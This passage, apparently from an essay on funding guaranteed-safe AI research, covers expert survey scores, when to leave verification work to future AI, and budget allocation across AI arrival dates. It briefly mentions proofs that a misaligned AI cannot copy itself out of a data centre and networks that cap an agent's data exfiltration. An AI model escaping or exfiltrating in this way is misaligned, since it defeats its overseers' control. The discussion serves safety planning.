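The project closest to GS AI was to provide provable assurance that a misaligned AI system cannot take specific actions, such as copying itself out of a data centre. It came tenth for importance, with 35.20 points. The top mark counts for 100 points and the next one down for only 10, so roughly a third of the experts gave it the top mark. Its cost-effectiveness score was 0.03. An online collection of AI security resources scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, at least 60 times as much, although its importance score was only 8.75.

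These figures shouldn't determine anyone's budget. A few votes can change them a great deal, the experts were recruited largely through professional networks, and the researchers could count existing efforts only if they were public. For a funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe, 60 resource libraries also can't replace one proof that an AI system can't escape. Still, the low score is reasonable evidence that such proofs looked difficult and that other people were already working on the problem.

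The section of the report on formal verification suggests that the effort estimate could soon be out of date, since AI coding agents may greatly reduce the work verification takes. It recommends looking for properties whose verification is critical for safety and newly practical. One example is a network that provably limits how much data an AI agent can send out. Building this is a much narrower task than building a world model of the economy, and companies could use it with their current AI agents.

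Neither survey asked the experts when they expected transformative AI, how long the window would be, or whether AI would do the research anyway. Two experts could therefore give GS AI the same low mark for different reasons, one because they think it will be too late and the other because they think AI will easily finish it. It would help to also ask how likely AI is to complete the work before it is needed if nobody funds it. Multiplying the score by one minus that probability would give a rough correction. If the probability were 70%, for example, formal verification's promise score would fall from 11.80 to about 3.5.

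### What to leave to later AI

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a broader version of that question in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make important decisions in quick succession. They argue that people can't always wait for more advanced AI to solve the problems, because some of these decisions will be hard to reverse and it makes sense to prepare for them now.

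For GS AI, this suggests leaving a job to later AI only if AI will be able to do it, somebody will assign it, people will be able to check the result, and enough time will remain to use it. Routine software proofs meet all four conditions unless very little time remains. An agreement between governments on an acceptable risk of catastrophe fails at least the first, since an AI system could draft the text but couldn't consent for the governments. World models fall in between, because AI could write much of one, but people would still need measurements and time to audit it.

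A funder could also prepare people to use the later AI. Experts who already know the modelling language when automated researchers arrive can start auditing at once. Training them would be a modest expense, and better AI would make their skill more valuable.

### Spreading money across arrival dates

How much to spend on each kind of work depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues for planning across the whole range of plausible dates. A funder who prepares only for 2029 will have neglected a decade or more of useful research if transformative AI comes in 2045, while preparing only for 2045 would leave nothing ready in 2029. For a funder with several grants to make, the natural response is to support some projects that produce results soon and others that need a long time.

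A simple model gives an idea of the proportions. Suppose that some projects help only if transformative AI comes early and others only if it comes late, and that in each case the benefit rises with the logarithm of spending, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument. If the probability of early arrival is *p*, and success then is worth *w* times as much as success later, the best share of the budget for early projects is:

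*pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

If transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and the stakes are equal in both scenarios, projects for early arrival should get 30% of the money. If success matters twice as much in the early scenario, their share rises to 46%. Even a funder who is fairly confident about the date should put some money into the less likely scenario, because the first few projects there do so much good.

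The proportions apply to the field as a whole. If other funders already put 70% of the field's money into early projects and the right figure is 46%, the next grant should go to a long-term project, even if the funder expects AI to arrive soon. A single foundation doesn't need to match the proportions in its own grants and can specialise in whatever the others neglect.

The logarithm is a bad guide for projects with a high minimum cost. A tenth of the money needed for a broad world model may buy no protection, and spreading a small budget over ten such projects could leave all of them unfinished. This is another reason to prefer "anytime" work in the early part of the portfolio, since such work is useful whenever it stops. The long-term part could include a few large, fully funded projects.

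Funders can also hold some money back. In May, Ammann still had unallocated programme funds for applications. Waiting lets a funder see which tasks AI has taken over, but it also delays the slow work, which most needs an early start. Delaying grants for proofs therefore makes more sense than delaying grants for measurements.

### How two funders can agree on the difficulty and still disagree

Suppose several funders are considering the same GS AI project at the start of 2027. They all accept that human researchers would need four years for the slow work and eight for the proofs, and that AI will write proofs 30 times as fast. A funded team would complete one year of the slow work each year until automated researchers take over. Without funding, the automated researchers would start from nothing. These figures are again invented.

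| Automated researchers arrive | Window | AI speeds up slow work by | Time they need with early funding | Time they need without it | Early funding is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 6 months | 2 times | 21 months | 27 months | Late |
| Start of 2028 | 24 months | 2 times | 21 months | 27 months | Decisive |
| Start of 2031 | 6 months | 2 times | 3.2 months | 27 months | Decisive |
| Start of 2031 | 36 months | 2 times | 3.2 months | 27 months | Redundant |
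| Start of 2031 | 12 months | 10 times | 3.2 months | 8 months | Redundant |

The first and third rows differ only in the arrival date, and three more years of preparation turn a hopeless project into a decisive one. The first and second rows differ only in the length of the window, and with the longer window the project is no longer hopeless. But in the fourth row the window is so long that automated researchers would have finished without any help. The last row has a shorter window, and funding is redundant there only because AI speeds up the slow work so much. If AI only doubled the speed of that work, the same project would be decisive.

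Funders would give each possibility some probability. Suppose one funder thinks there is a 70% chance that the project is late, a 20% chance that it is decisive and a 10% chance that it is redundant, while a second funder puts these chances at 10%, 60% and 30%. With a step payoff, the project's expected value is 20% of V for the first funder and 60% of V for the second. If both could instead fund secure software worth 40% of V, the first would choose the software and the second would choose GS AI, although they agree about every technical detail of the project.

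A third funder might give the GS AI project a 10% chance of being late, 20% of being decisive and 70% of being redundant. This funder would also value the project at 20% of V and choose the software. But if governments imposed long waits between generations of AI models, the first funder would become more interested in GS AI, because the project might now finish in time. The third would become less interested, because automated researchers would have even longer to do the work.
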